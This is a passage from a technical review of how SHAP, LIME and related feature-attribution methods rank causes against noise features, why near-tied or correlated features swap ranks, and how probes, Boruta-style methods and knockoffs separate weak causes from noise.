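Yet it is hard to see how accurate networks could be so wrong. A linear rule with weights in the proportions that SHAP reported would misclassify about 19% of inputs if "yes" and "no" were equally common, whereas the three networks averaged errors of 2% to 6% across all scenarios. The thesis gives no separate accuracy for this dataset, so the networks may have fitted it badly, or one class may have been so rare that the error reduced accuracy only slightly. A mistake in handling the data is also possible, since otherwise three networks of different depth must have gone wrong in almost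 the same way. Shuffling the values of cause B and measuring how much accuracy each network lost would have helped to separate these possibilities.

SHAP also missed the true shares in a dataset with three causes and no noise features, giving 0.32, 0.63 and 0.05 when the true shares were 0.39, 0.40 and 0.21. Its absolute errors add up to about 0.46 there and 0.56 in the cause B case (five-layer network), against 0.02 in the nine-feature case. Across scenario one, this total averaged 0.262 for SHAP and 0.311 for LIME, so errors far larger than those in the nine-feature case must have been common.

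Even so, cause B ranked above the noise features. The scores sum to one, so the four noise features together scored at most about 0.06, while B scored at least 0.10. B stayed above them because it was strong to begin with. A weaker cause that lost three quarters of its score could easily have fallen below the noise.

### More noise features and fewer examples

The Alberta datasets have hundreds of rows per feature, more than the other tests had. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues, 2025) used small datasets with two features, and *ChaosMining* (2024) added 100 noise features by default. *RoSHAP* (Xiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) had the lowest ratio, with more features than rows.

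| Test | Noise features | Rows | Rows per feature | Randomness in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashrafi Asli, nine-feature case | 1 | 10,000 | About 1,100 | None in the formula |
| Ayad and colleagues, datasets with one cause | 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 0%, 25% or 50% of outcomes flipped |
| *ChaosMining*, default setting | 100 | 10,000 | Just under 100 | Label noise of 0.01 |
| Xiang and colleagues | 990 | 600 | 0.6 | The two classes overlap on every feature |

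Xiang and colleagues mixed ten informative features (signals) with 990 noise features and trained XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees. They drew the outcome first and generated the signals from it, so the signals are effects of the outcome rather than causes, but the task of finding them among the noise is the same. After one round of training, SHAP ranked four signals in the top four places. The other six came 12th, 31st, 333rd, 387th, 669th and 670th, and the one in 669th place, which scored zero, was the strongest of the ten signals.

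Too few rows can explain only part of this. For the weakest signal, the two classes' averages should differ by about 2.7 standard errors, which is less than the largest difference expected by chance among 990 noise features. Noise will therefore often outrank it, whatever the explanation method. But for the strongest signal, the averages should differ by about ten standard errors, far more than noise can match. When Xiang and colleagues retrained the model 1,000 times on resampled data, it used that signal every time. The zero in the single run was either a very rare accident or a result of some difference in the set-up.

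LIME ranked the same signal second. If a model ignores a feature, LIME's score for that feature reflects only sampling noise, so the two methods had probably explained different trained models. Xiang and colleagues' table comparing them therefore can't show that LIME is better at finding signals. LIME also failed on three of the ten signals, giving each a score of zero.

*ChaosMining* also suggests that the ranking depends on the model, although it tested four other attribution methods and not LIME or SHAP. Three of the methods use a network's gradients or internal signals, and the fourth removes features and records the change in output. The test measured the share of true features that appeared at the top of each ranking. For all four methods, this share was higher when the network predicted better. More data, fewer noise features and less noise in the outcome all helped. Wider networks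 did worse, possibly because their extra units memorised the noise.

Noise features can also change how other features rank without ranking highest themselves. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) describes networks that classify samples using combined measurements of several kinds of biological molecule. As the number of added noise features grew, the SHAP ranking of the original molecules agreed less with the ranking from networks trained without noise.

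### When the outcome is mostly chance

In half of Ayad and colleagues' 24 datasets, only the first of two features determines the outcome, and the second is irrelevant. To vary the randomness, they flipped none, a quarter or half of the outcomes at random, then trained decision trees and random forests.

With a quarter of the outcomes flipped, no model could be more than about 75% accurate, and the trees reached 69% to 72%. By their own measure, they still gave the causal feature at least 97% of the importance. Flipping half the outcomes makes them random, so the causal feature has no more bearing on the recorded outcome than the irrelevant one, and neither order is correct. In that case, the tree gave the irrelevant feature 61% of the importance when the two features were independent and all of it when they were weakly correlated.

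Ayad and colleagues conclude that LIME overrates irrelevant features and advise against using it on data that contain them. Some of the excess importance may come from the trees rather than from LIME, because the comparison includes the coin-toss datasets, where the trees did use the second feature.

The type of model also mattered. With independent features and no outcomes flipped, a single tree ignored the irrelevant feature, whereas a random forest gave it 16% of the importance. Both were 100% accurate. The difference is probably because random forests usually choose each split from a random subset of the features, so with two features, many splits can use only the irrelevant one. When the correlation between the features was 0.9, the same feature's share of importance in the forest rose to 39%.

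In the original LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately created misleading patterns by adding ten artificial features to product reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other, but in the test data it appeared in 10% of both. They call these features "noisy", but in the training data the features carried real information about the outcome that a model could use.

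They then trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracy differed by at most 0.1 percentage points and whose test accuracy differed by at least 5 percentage points. A simulated user looked at LIME explanations, marked every artificial feature they showed as untrustworthy, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on those features. Across 800 runs, LIME led to the better forest more often than a method that removed the most influential features one by one. LIME therefore does well on this test by showing an artificial feature when the model uses it. In a separate test on models that used at most ten words per review, LIME's ten-word explanations recovered over 90% of the words used.

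### Causes that matter only for some inputs

*Learning to Explain* (2018) introduced L2X, which trains a second network to pick the most informative features for each input, and compared it with KernelSHAP and LIME on four artificial tasks with ten features each. In the first, the outcome depends on the product of two features, and the other eight are noise. KernelSHAP was among the best methods, even though the outcome is so random that a perfect model would be right only about 63% of the time. In the second, where the outcome depends on the squares of four features and the other six are noise, all methods came close to a perfect ranking.

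L2X beat both LIME and SHAP on the third task, which also has four causes and six noise features. The log-odds of the outcome are

$$-100\sin(2x_1)+2|x_2|+x_3+e^{-x_4}.$$

For about 95% of inputs, the sine term has an absolute value above 7, so the other three causes, $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$, rarely change which outcome is more likely. A network could ignore these three almost entirely and still predict well. *Learning to Explain* uses the network's error rate as evidence that it had learned the true features and ignored the noise, but a low error rate is weak evidence of that on this task. If LIME or SHAP ranked any of the three among the noise, that ranking may have described the network correctly.

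The measure of success, the median rank of the causal features for each input, was also lenient. With four causal features and six noise features, the median is 2.5 if the causal features take the first four places. It is still 2.5 if one of them drops from fourth to tenth, below all the noise features.

In the fourth task, the first feature is a switch that determines which of two sets of four features matters. L2X did best again, but later work found that such switches are hard for it too. L2X also requires the user to fix the number of features in advance. *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) removed this requirement. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) tested L2X and INVASE on artificial data with a switch, with 10,000 rows each for training and testing. On three datasets, 19% to 22% of the features that L2X selected were irrelevant. L2X selected the switch for only 24%,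 31% and 62% of inputs, although the switch is a cause for every input.

LIME can miss such local causes, even when the model has learned them, if its altered copies cover too wide an area. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes a test with eight features, three of which divided the data into six regions. Different features determined the outcome within each region. When LIME drew copies with the full spread of the data, it found the three dividing features but missed the local ones. With a tenth of that spread, it picked up the local features. The error came from LIME's settings, so retraining the model would not fix it. The features LIME selected also changed from run to run because of sampling noise.

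### Does an accurate model give the right ranking?

The clearest evidence on how the trained model contributes to wrong rankings comes from business research. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) generated 81 datasets of 5,000 rows with 10, 20 or 30 original features. They varied the correlation between features and the number of squared terms and interactions, and kept the noise low. For each dataset, they chose the best of many models. They then applied SHAP to both the chosen model and the true formula, compared the two rankings, and did the same with LIME. Because the same method produces both rankings, any difference between them must come from the trained model, apart from sampling noise.

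The rankings agreed well on average, but for SHAP the rank correlation (1 means identical orders, 0 means no relation) fell to about 0.5 in the worst cases. Correlation between features lowered agreement the most. The datasets contained no deliberate noise features, but Wang and colleagues drew the coefficients uniformly between −1 and 1, so some causes had almost no effect and were close to noise.

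Higher model accuracy improved the explanations but did not guarantee a correct ranking. For each dataset, Wang and colleagues compared ten models whose accuracies were within three percentage points of one another. In one case, a feature that ranked first of twenty in one model ranked eleventh in another. SHAP fills in absent features from a set of background examples, and increasing that set from 500 to 2,000 made no significant difference.

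*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compares how much retraining and KernelSHAP's sampling noise change the order of features. With 30 features, retraining a neural network 20 times made the order of 380 of the 435 pairs unstable (87%). Sampling noise made only 47 pairs unstable with 50 background examples and 18 with 200. The paper is about correlated features, which let equally good models differ more, so 87% is probably too high for causes that are independent of one another.

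Retraining a model can reveal an unreliable ranking that an accuracy test would miss. Across the 81 datasets of Wang and colleagues, the SHAP rankings of equally accurate models were closer to the true ranking when they agreed more with one another (correlation 0.79). How often the models made the same predictions was barely related to how close their rankings were to the true one (correlation 0.09).

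## Why do causes of nearly equal strength change places?

Causes of nearly equal strength change places because every score contains some error, which can be larger than the difference between the causes. Two such swaps occur in the nine-feature dataset that Ashrafi Asli generated with eight independent causes and one noise feature.

| Feature | Name in the thesis | True share | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
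| Cause 2 | W3 | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.215 |
| Cause 3 | T | 0.216 | 0.214 | 0.219 |
| Cause 6 | W2 | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.023 |
| Cause 8 | W6 | 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.008 |

SHAP ranks Cause 3 above Cause 2, although Cause 2 is stronger by 0.001. LIME gets that pair right but ranks Cause 8 above Cause 6, which is three times as strong. (The text of the thesis describes SHAP's swap as one between T and W2. Those two are far apart, so it must mean T and W3.)

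Causes 2 and 3 are a *near tie*, meaning their true contributions differ by less than the variation in their estimated scores. They are also among the strongest causes in the dataset, so closeness alone is enough to make causes change places, although Ashrafi Asli attributes the errors to contributions that are both very small and very close together.

### The chance of a swap

Suppose one cause is stronger than another by a true gap $g$. The estimated difference between their scores is $g$ plus an error. If the error follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the causes change places whenever the error falls below $-g$, which has probability

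$$P(\text{swap})=\Phi(-g/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. With $\sigma=0.005$, a gap of 0.001 leads to a swap about 42% of the time, a gap of 0.005 about 16% and a gap of 0.01 about 2%. Two exactly equal causes come out in either order half the time.

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores, not of either score. If the scores have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.0035, $\sigma$ is about 0.005. It is larger if one score tends to rise when the other falls, as happens when the same credit is split between two features.

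The Alberta table allows a rough estimate of $\sigma$. Across the nine features, the typical error of a single score is about 0.003 for SHAP and 0.006 for LIME, which makes $\sigma$ about 0.004 for SHAP and 0.009 for LIME. With errors of that size, both methods were almost as likely to reverse Causes 2 and 3 as to order them correctly. LIME had about a 4% chance of swapping Causes 6 and 8, but several other pairs in the dataset are about as close, so one such swap isn't surprising. SHAP kept Causes 6 and 8 well apart, which suggests that the network had learned the difference and that the error came from LIME.

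*The Attribution Impossibility* uses the same formula for the chance that retraining a model swaps two features. It compares the prediction with the observed rate for 1,325 pairs of correlated features from six datasets:

| Gap divided by $\sigma$ | Pairs | Predicted swaps | Observed swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 674 | 40% | 18% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 261 | 23% | 23% |
| 1 to 1.28 | 99 | 13% | 15% |
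| 1.28 to 1.96 | 63 | 5% | 5% |
| 1.96 to 3 | 115 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 3 or more | 113 | 0% | 0% |

The formula works well except for the closest pairs, where it predicts too many swaps. This may be because the trees rarely use some features, and two scores of exactly zero don't count as a swap. Part of the agreement between predicted and observed swaps is automatic, because the gaps, the values of $\sigma$ and the observed swaps all come from the same trained models.

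### Which errors can more computation remove?

Four kinds of variation contribute to $\sigma$. If they are independent, their variances add up.

| Source | What varies | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling inside the explainer | LIME's altered copies, KernelSHAP's coalitions | More samples from the same model |
| Background data | The rows that fill in absent features | More background rows, up to the whole dataset |
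| Training seed | Starting weights, random choices during training | Averaging scores over many trained models |
| Training sample | The cases that happened to enter the data | More data |

More computation reduces the sampling error inside the explainer, but halving that error takes four times as many samples. TreeSHAP has no such error because it computes its scores exactly. More computation also removes the error from using only some of the available background rows, and it makes it possible to train more models. It cannot remove the error from the training sample, because it doesn't add borrowers to the bank's data.

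*The Attribution Impossibility* compares some of these sources on a breast-cancer dataset with 569 tumour samples and 30 measurements of cell nuclei. Two of the measurements, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", describe the largest nuclei in a sample and have a correlation of 0.98. They never swapped ranks when the neural network stayed fixed and only KernelSHAP's random background rows changed, but they swapped in 40% of cases when the network was new each time.

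The paper also compares the effects of the seed and the training sample, using XGBoost. Changing only the seed made 67 of the 435 feature pairs unstable, meaning that they swapped more than 10% of the time. Keeping the seed fixed and training on different random subsets of 80% of the rows made 45 pairs unstable. The second figure understates the effect of the training sample because the subsets overlap heavily. A simple average would vary only half as much across these subsets as across entirely new samples of the full size.

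When its random subsampling is switched off, XGBoost produces the same model and the same ranking for every seed. The ranking still depends on which rows were in the training data, so it can put two causes of nearly equal strength in the wrong order even when every rerun gives the same result.

To measure the explainers' own noise, Patel trained one random forest on census data with twelve features and explained its predictions for the same 120 people several times. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME, and the top three features were usually the same. Age's share of the total score varied about five times as much between LIME runs as between KernelSHAP runs.

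Some of this difference comes from the settings. KernelSHAP used 1,500 coalitions with 40 background rows each, or about 60,000 model inputs per explanation, while LIME used 5,000. If LIME's noise falls with the square root of the number of inputs, using twelve times as many would reduce it by a factor of about 3.5 and remove most of the difference.

Patel then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band, using six different sets of bands. KernelSHAP's score for age changed by more than its noise with all six sets, but LIME's did so with only two, each of which had three bands. The smaller LIME changes may be real, since Patel used the same random copies before and after the replacement, but a user comparing two ordinary LIME runs could not tell them from noise.

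### Testing whether a rank is reliable

Goldwasser and Hooker developed tests that show which ranks would stay the same if the explainer were rerun. They treat each estimated score as normally distributed around its exact value, with a variance estimated from the samples. To verify first place, they test whether the top feature's exact score is higher than every other feature's. They calculate the p-value given that this feature came first, because a feature often comes first partly through sampling error in its favor, which would make an ordinary test too lenient.

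When the runner-up is the hardest rival to rule out, the test takes a simple form. At an error rate of 5%, the top feature passes if

$$\frac{\hat\phi_1-\hat\phi_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}>1.96,$$

where $\hat\phi_1$ and $\hat\phi_2$ are the two highest scores and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ their standard errors. The procedure then tests second place against everything below it, and continues until a test fails. The chance that any of the verified ranks is wrong is at most 5%. A separate test checks only which features belong in the top five, or another chosen number, regardless of their order.

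Goldwasser and Hooker applied the tests to SHAP scores for neural networks on five datasets, with 30 inputs from each and 50 repetitions per input. The error rates stayed within the guaranteed limits, but the tests could verify little of many rankings. On a German dataset of 1,000 credit applicants with 20 features, the tests at the 5% level failed to verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs. The median number of verified ranks was one, and it rose only to two at the 20% level.

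Drawing more samples helps separate two features if the gap $g$ between them is not too small. The number needed is proportional to $1/g^2$, so halving the gap quadruples it. Goldwasser and Hooker's StableSHAP algorithm draws new samples only for features whose order is still uncertain. For one person in the census data, it needed only the initial 100 samples for marital status, which clearly ranked first, and drew the rest for features with closer scores.

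Their other algorithm, SPRT-SHAP, keeps sampling until a test designed for repeated checking verifies the features' order. Within its sampling budget, it verified the order of the top two features on four of the five datasets but the order of the top five on only one. If two features have exactly equal scores, no number of samples will verify their order.

These guarantees apply to one trained model. If the bank retrains its model, the tests may correctly verify income as the top feature in the old model and debt as the top feature in the new one.

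### How correlation turns clear gaps into near ties

Retraining swaps features most easily when they are correlated, and linear regression shows why. Take two features with standard deviation 1 and correlation $\rho$, and let $s$ be the spread of the outcome that the regression leaves unexplained. With $n$ training examples, the difference between the two estimated coefficients varies from sample to sample with standard deviation

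$$\sigma=s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n(1-\rho)}}.$$

Suppose the true coefficients differ by 0.05, with 8,000 examples and $s=1$. If the features are uncorrelated, $\sigma$ is 0.016 and the features swap places less than 0.1% of the time. At a correlation of 0.9, $\sigma$ is 0.05 and they swap 16% of the time. At 0.98, $\sigma$ is 0.11 and they swap 33% of the time. Swaps become more common because only examples with one feature high and the other low show which feature matters more, and highly correlated features have few such examples.

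*The Attribution Impossibility* states a theorem about rankings of such features. It considers three properties that a user might want from a ranking:

- It is *faithful* to a model if it puts feature A above feature B whenever the model gives A the higher score.
- It is *stable* if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- It is *complete* if it puts one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties.

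The theorem assumes that, for any two features A and B in a correlated group, training can produce one model in which A scores higher than B and another in which B scores higher than A. The paper calls this the Rashomon property. Under this assumption, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

To prove this, suppose a ranking had all three properties. Because it is complete, it puts either A above B or B above A. Say it puts A above B. Because it is stable, it does so for every model, including the one that scores B higher. But to be faithful to that model, it would have to put B above A, which is a contradiction. The proof assistant Lean has checked the argument.

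The theorem therefore depends almost entirely on its assumption. The paper derives this assumption for interchangeable features, which can be swapped without changing the distribution of the data, provided that the training method treats both alike and almost never gives them equal scores. Each order then has a probability of one half. Few real causes are exactly interchangeable. For other pairs, the theorem applies even if only one model reverses the order, so it doesn't show whether the order changes in half of all models or in one out of a million.

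The paper's simulations give a better idea of the frequency. They use two correlated causes whose effects differ by a known amount:

| Correlation | No difference | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 52% | 44% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 50% | 48% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 48% |

The exact thresholds are uncertain. A second simulation at a correlation of 0.9 found no swaps once the effects differed by 0.2 (1.1 for one cause and 0.9 for the other), whereas the table gives 48%.

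Real data show that a high correlation is not enough by itself. *The Attribution Impossibility* trained 50 XGBoost models on the breast-cancer data and found these swap rates:

| Pair | Correlation | Swap rate |
|---|---|---|
| Worst perimeter and worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Mean concavity and mean concave points | 0.96 | 42% |
| Worst radius and worst perimeter | 0.99 | 36% |
| Mean radius and mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |
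| Mean area and mean concave points | 0.82 | 2% |

Worst perimeter and worst area are correlated and have similar average scores, 0.940 and 0.901. By contrast, the paper found no unstable pairs in 32,581 loans from Lending Club. A borrower's age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86 in that data, but age contributes about three times as much to the predictions.

To find out how common the problem is, the paper surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 XGBoost models on each. In 71 of the datasets, at least two features had a correlation above 0.5. In 52 of the 77 (68%), at least one such pair swapped places in more than 10% of the models. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

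The paper calls 68% a conservative estimate, because testing only 20 models often misses a pair whose true swap rate is just above 10%. But the survey can also overestimate instability. A pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the 10% threshold, and one such pair is enough to count the whole dataset as unstable. With ten independent pairs like this, the dataset would count as unstable more than half the time. The figure therefore shows that swaps are widespread in benchmark data, but it doesn't show that 68% of rankings are badly wrong.

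### Averaging over models and reporting ties

*The Attribution Impossibility* proposes giving up completeness as the remedy. In its method, DASH, the analyst trains many models with different seeds, averages each feature's global SHAP score across them, and reports a tie when the averages are too close to separate.

Averaging over $M$ models leaves the gap $g$ unchanged and divides $\sigma$ by $\sqrt M$. The chance that the averages are in the wrong order is therefore $\Phi(-g\sqrt M/\sigma)$, and keeping it below 5% requires about $2.71\,\sigma^2/g^2$ models. For worst perimeter and worst area, whose gap is about 0.15 times $\sigma$, that is about 120 models.

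In simulations with correlations from 0.5 to 0.9, single models swapped correlated features 16% to 19% of the time, and averages of 25 models did so 3% to 4% of the time. Repeating SHAP on resampled data for one model didn't lower the swap rate, because it reduces only the explainer's noise. On the breast-cancer data, the swap rate for worst perimeter and worst area fell from 45% with one model to 30% with averages of 25 and zero with averages of 50. The zero probably means little, because only 50 models were trained and so only one average of 50 was possible.

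Averaging alone cannot settle the order of two exactly equal causes, however many models the analyst trains, because their average scores will still differ slightly by chance and either can come out ahead. The paper proves that the averages are exactly equal only when each feature leads in the same number of models. This rarely happens, so the analyst needs a rule for declaring ties. The paper divides the average difference by its standard error, $\sigma/\sqrt M$, and treats the order as unreliable if the result is below 1.96.

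A result above 1.96 makes the order of the averages reliable, but single models can still rank the pair the other way. The paper states that this happens at most about 2.5% of the time, but its own formula gives a limit of $\Phi(-1.96/\sqrt M)$, which is 19% for $M = 5$ models and 35% for $M = 25$. A bank could therefore use 25 models to rank income above debt with confidence, then deploy a single model in which debt scores higher.

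This matters to a borrower who wants to know why a particular model refused a loan. In a simulated lending process with five correlated income features, the main reason given for refusal varied across 25 models for 43% of 6,602 refused applicants. Averaging scores across models gives each applicant a single answer, but it describes the training procedure and may not match the model that made the decision. For questions about a deployed model, the paper recommends reporting that model's own scores with a warning about unstable pairs.

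Averaging over seeds also leaves the error from the training sample in place, because every model learns from the same rows. If the weaker of two causes looks stronger in those rows by chance, averaging over more models won't correct the order.

### Near ties between uncorrelated causes

The theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility* covers only pairs of features within a correlated group, so it does not show that retraining must change the order of uncorrelated features. The paper lists zero correlation as one way to escape the theorem. The survey checked only pairs with correlations above 0.5, and the simulations with known effect differences also start at 0.5.

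Uncorrelated causes can also change places. Two independent causes with the same effect are just as interchangeable as two correlated ones, so with finite data some models will rely more on one and some on the other. The Alberta causes were independent, and SHAP still put two of them in the wrong order. Without correlation, however, $\sigma$ is smaller, so a much smaller gap is enough to keep two causes in order, and more data can separate any two causes that are not exactly equal.

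However, the amount of data needed can be impractical. Suppose that $\sigma$ in the Alberta dataset is 0.005, comes entirely from the training sample, and is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training rows. To reduce the chance of a swap between Causes 2 and 3 to 2.5%, $\sigma$ would have to fall to about a tenth of that, which would take roughly 800,000 training rows instead of 8,000.

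## How can a weak cause be told from noise?

An analyst can tell a weak cause from noise by adding features known to be noise and checking whether the cause scores higher than they do. This works well with plenty of data, but it cannot identify a feature as non-causal if that feature helps the model predict.

The ranking has no cut-off between causes and noise. Because global scores average absolute values, every feature the model uses, including any noise feature, scores above zero. In the bank's ranking, the last digit scores 0.9 and rent 0.7, but these scores don't show which features are causes. Rank-verification tests don't help either, since with enough samples they would only confirm that this model relies more on the digit than on rent.

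### The best of many noise features

Suppose each noise feature's global score is the absolute value of a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, as in the earlier linear regression. The more noise features there are, the higher their top score. The last two columns below give the chance that a cause with a true score of $2\sigma$ or $4\sigma$, estimated with the same error, ranks above every noise feature.

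| Noise features | Expected highest noise score | Cause of $2\sigma$ beats them all | Cause of $4\sigma$ beats them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.8\sigma$ | 86% | Over 99% |
| 10 | $1.9\sigma$ | 55% | 97% |
| 100 | $2.7\sigma$ | 24% | 88% |
| 1,000 | $3.4\sigma$ | 9% | 71% |

A cause that usually ranks above one noise feature will therefore usually rank below the highest of a hundred. More data helps, since four times as many training examples halve $\sigma$ and turn a $2\sigma$ cause into a $4\sigma$ one. Deleting columns before training also helps if they cannot matter.

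### Random probes and shuffled copies

A *random probe* is a column of random numbers that the analyst adds to the data before training to see what score chance alone can produce. One probe in one run is a poor threshold, because a noise feature is as likely to score above it as below. Sinha, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *When Features Beat Noise*, prove that a noise feature beats all $l$ probes with probability $1/(l+1)$ if its score and theirs are statistically interchangeable. Of 100 noise features, about 50 would beat a single probe, 17 would beat five probes, and one would beat a hundred. The last digit on the bank's form is in effect a single probe, so rent's failure to beat it is only weak evidence about rent.

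Boruta, a method first developed for random forests, creates as many probes as there are features. *Embedded all relevant feature selection with Random Ferns* (2016) describes the procedure:

1. Copy every feature and shuffle each copy's values among the rows. The copy keeps the feature's distribution but loses its link to the outcome.
2. Train a model on the originals and the copies together, and find the highest score among the copies.
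3. Give a hit to every original feature that scores higher than that.
4. Repeat with fresh shuffles. Confirm a feature once it has hits in significantly more than half of the runs, and reject it once it has hits in significantly fewer. Some features may remain undecided.

Boruta's threshold rises automatically with the number of features, as the table above suggests it should. BorutaShap follows the same procedure using SHAP scores, but works only with tree-based models. A related method, shapicant, shuffles the outcome instead of the features, retrains the model many times, and checks whether a feature's SHAP scores are higher with the real outcome than with the shuffled ones.

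Doubling the number of columns slows training, so *Powershap* (Verhaeghe, Van Der Donckt and colleagues, 2022) adds only one random feature and repeats the training. Each run draws a new random feature, trains the model on 80% of the rows and computes global SHAP scores on the rest. A feature's p-value is the share of runs in which it scores below the random feature's average over all runs. The method starts with ten runs, estimates how many it needs for reliable results, and keeps the features with p-values below 0.01.

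That p-value is too low. A feature that wins all ten runs gets a p-value of zero. The standard correction adds one to both the losses and the runs, which would give 1/11, or 9%. Verhaeghe and colleagues acknowledge this and keep the simpler formula because it needs fewer runs. Although the 0.01 setting worked in their tests, it does not guarantee that only 1% of noise features get through.

Madakkatel and Hyppönen (2024), in *LLpowershap*, change both the score and the threshold. They use SHAP to divide the model's error on unseen data, instead of its prediction, among the features. They keep the signs of the SHAP values, so the effects of a noise feature that improves some predictions and worsens others nearly cancel on average, instead of adding up as absolute values would. Their threshold is the highest score among five random features with different distributions. When they used only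 one random feature, more noise features passed the threshold, in one example 15 instead of none.

The methods were compared on artificial data with up to 500 features. The table shows results for 500 features and 5,000 rows. The last column averages results over datasets in which 3% to 90% of the features were informative.

| Method | Found, of 50 informative | Found, of 250 informative | Noise features selected |
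|---|---|---|---|
| LLpowershap | 50 | 201 | 0.88 |
| PowerSHAP | 50 | 214 | 3.92 |
| BorutaShap | 34 | 66 | 0.04 |
| shapicant | 42 | 85 | 1.04 |

These datasets had about 314 noise features on average, so PowerSHAP selected roughly 1% of them. BorutaShap selected almost none, but it missed about three quarters of the informative features when there were 250. When there were only 15, every method found them all. Shapicant did worst on the small datasets. With 20 features and 10,000 rows, it selected 5.8 noise features on average, nearly half of those present, possibly because shuffling the outcome removes every signal at once, so the comparison model differs from the real one in much more than the feature being tested.

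Many of the misses occurred because the model could not learn all 450 informative features, out of 500 in total, from 5,000 rows. In their own version of this test, Verhaeghe and colleagues repeatedly removed the features PowerSHAP had found and reran it on the rest until it found no new ones. This raised the number found from about 170 to 330 without adding any noise features.

### Repeated runs on the same data

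All these methods repeat the training on the same rows, so a chance link between the last digit and default is present in every run, while a fresh probe has a new chance link each time. If every feature were noise and training added no randomness, the original feature with the strongest chance link would be as strong as a typical best shuffled copy. Boruta would then confirm at least one noise feature about half the time, however often it repeated the comparison. BorutaShap did better in Madakkatel and Hyppönen's tests, averaging at most 0.16 false selections per dataset.

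The problem is more serious in the test that Sinha and colleagues propose. They add one to five random features once, resample the rows many times, and retrain the model on each sample. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, corrected for testing many features, then checks whether each real feature tends to score above the best random one. Their proof that false selections stay below the chosen level treats the resampled datasets as independent, although they all come from the same rows. With five random features, about one noise feature in six has a stronger chance link to the outcome than any of the five, and further resampling makes the test more likely to select it.

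The simulation results are consistent with this. With 50 features, 20 of them causes, and 1,000 rows, the test selected between 12% and 29% of the irrelevant features (about four to nine out of 30), depending on how strongly the features were correlated. Some of these selections are not errors by the test's standard, because it checks only whether a feature is independent of the outcome, and an irrelevant feature correlated with a cause is not independent of it. But the test selected at least 12% of the irrelevant features even in the setting without correlation, where they were pure noise.

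Sinha and colleagues conclude that their method consistently outperforms Boruta and knockoffs (explained below), but their results are more mixed:

| Rows | Causes found, new test | Causes found, knockoffs | Irrelevant features selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | About 65% at all correlations | 76%, falling to 29% as correlation rises | Near the chosen level for the new test, and close to zero at higher correlations |
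| 3,000 | 76% to 91% | 79% to 92% | About 5% for knockoffs, more for the new test |

So the new test is better for small, correlated datasets, and knockoffs are better for large ones. Neither could find all the causes, because the coefficients were drawn evenly between −2 and 2 and some were close to zero. With 900 features and 300 rows, the new test found at best a quarter of the true signals, and knockoffs found almost none. The paper gives the number of true signals in that case as 20 in one place and 700 in another, so the number of false selections is unclear.

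### Knockoffs

A shuffled copy has no correlation with any other feature, so a real feature can score above it without affecting the outcome. *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (Blesch, Watson and Wright, 2022) shows this with a confounder that causes both a feature and the outcome. The feature has no effect on the outcome and adds nothing to a prediction that already uses the confounder. Shuffling its values still gave it a positive importance score in a random forest, because the forest made some use of it. Replacing its values with a knockoff copy instead gave a score of about zero.

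A *knockoff* is an artificial copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features as the original. *Knockoffs for the Mass* (Roquero Gimenez, Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) requires that the analyst generate the copies without using the outcome, and that swapping any set of features with their copies leave the joint distribution of the features and copies unchanged.

The analyst then trains a model on the originals and copies together and computes $W_j=Z_j-\tilde Z_j$, where $Z_j$ is the score of feature $j$ and $\tilde Z_j$ that of its copy. If a feature tells nothing about the outcome beyond what the other features tell, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with $W_j\le -t$ therefore estimates how many useless features have $W_j\ge t$. The analyst chooses the smallest threshold $t$ for which

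$$\frac{\#\{j:W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le q$$

and keeps the features with $W_j\ge t$. If 20 features lie above $t$ and four lie below $-t$, about four of the 20 are probably false, which is just acceptable for $q=20\%$.

This procedure controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false features among those selected. The guarantee holds for any model and any relationship between the features and the outcome, as long as the copies are valid. A poor model makes the procedure miss more causes but does not increase the false discovery rate. SHAP scores can serve as the $Z_j$. *Data-driven sparse identification of governing PDEs via knockoff filters and multi-criteria trade-offs* (2026) shows that the difference between a feature's SHAP score and its copy's meets the requirements if training is deterministic and does not depend on the order of the columns.

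Under the strict version of the guarantee, the procedure can miss real causes when there are few of them. This version adds one to the count of negative features, so at $q=20\%$ the procedure must select at least five features or none. On a loan form with three real causes and no other useful features, it would usually select nothing, however strong the causes were.

In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures*, Wen, Ren and Zou (2026) measured how many causes knockoffs miss. They generated data with 300 features and a linear outcome, used Lasso coefficients as scores, and set the target false discovery rate at 20%.

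| Rows | Found, 15 causes | False discovery rate | Found, 60 causes | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 27% | 2.5% | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| 500 | 70% | 9.9% | 34% | 1.6% |
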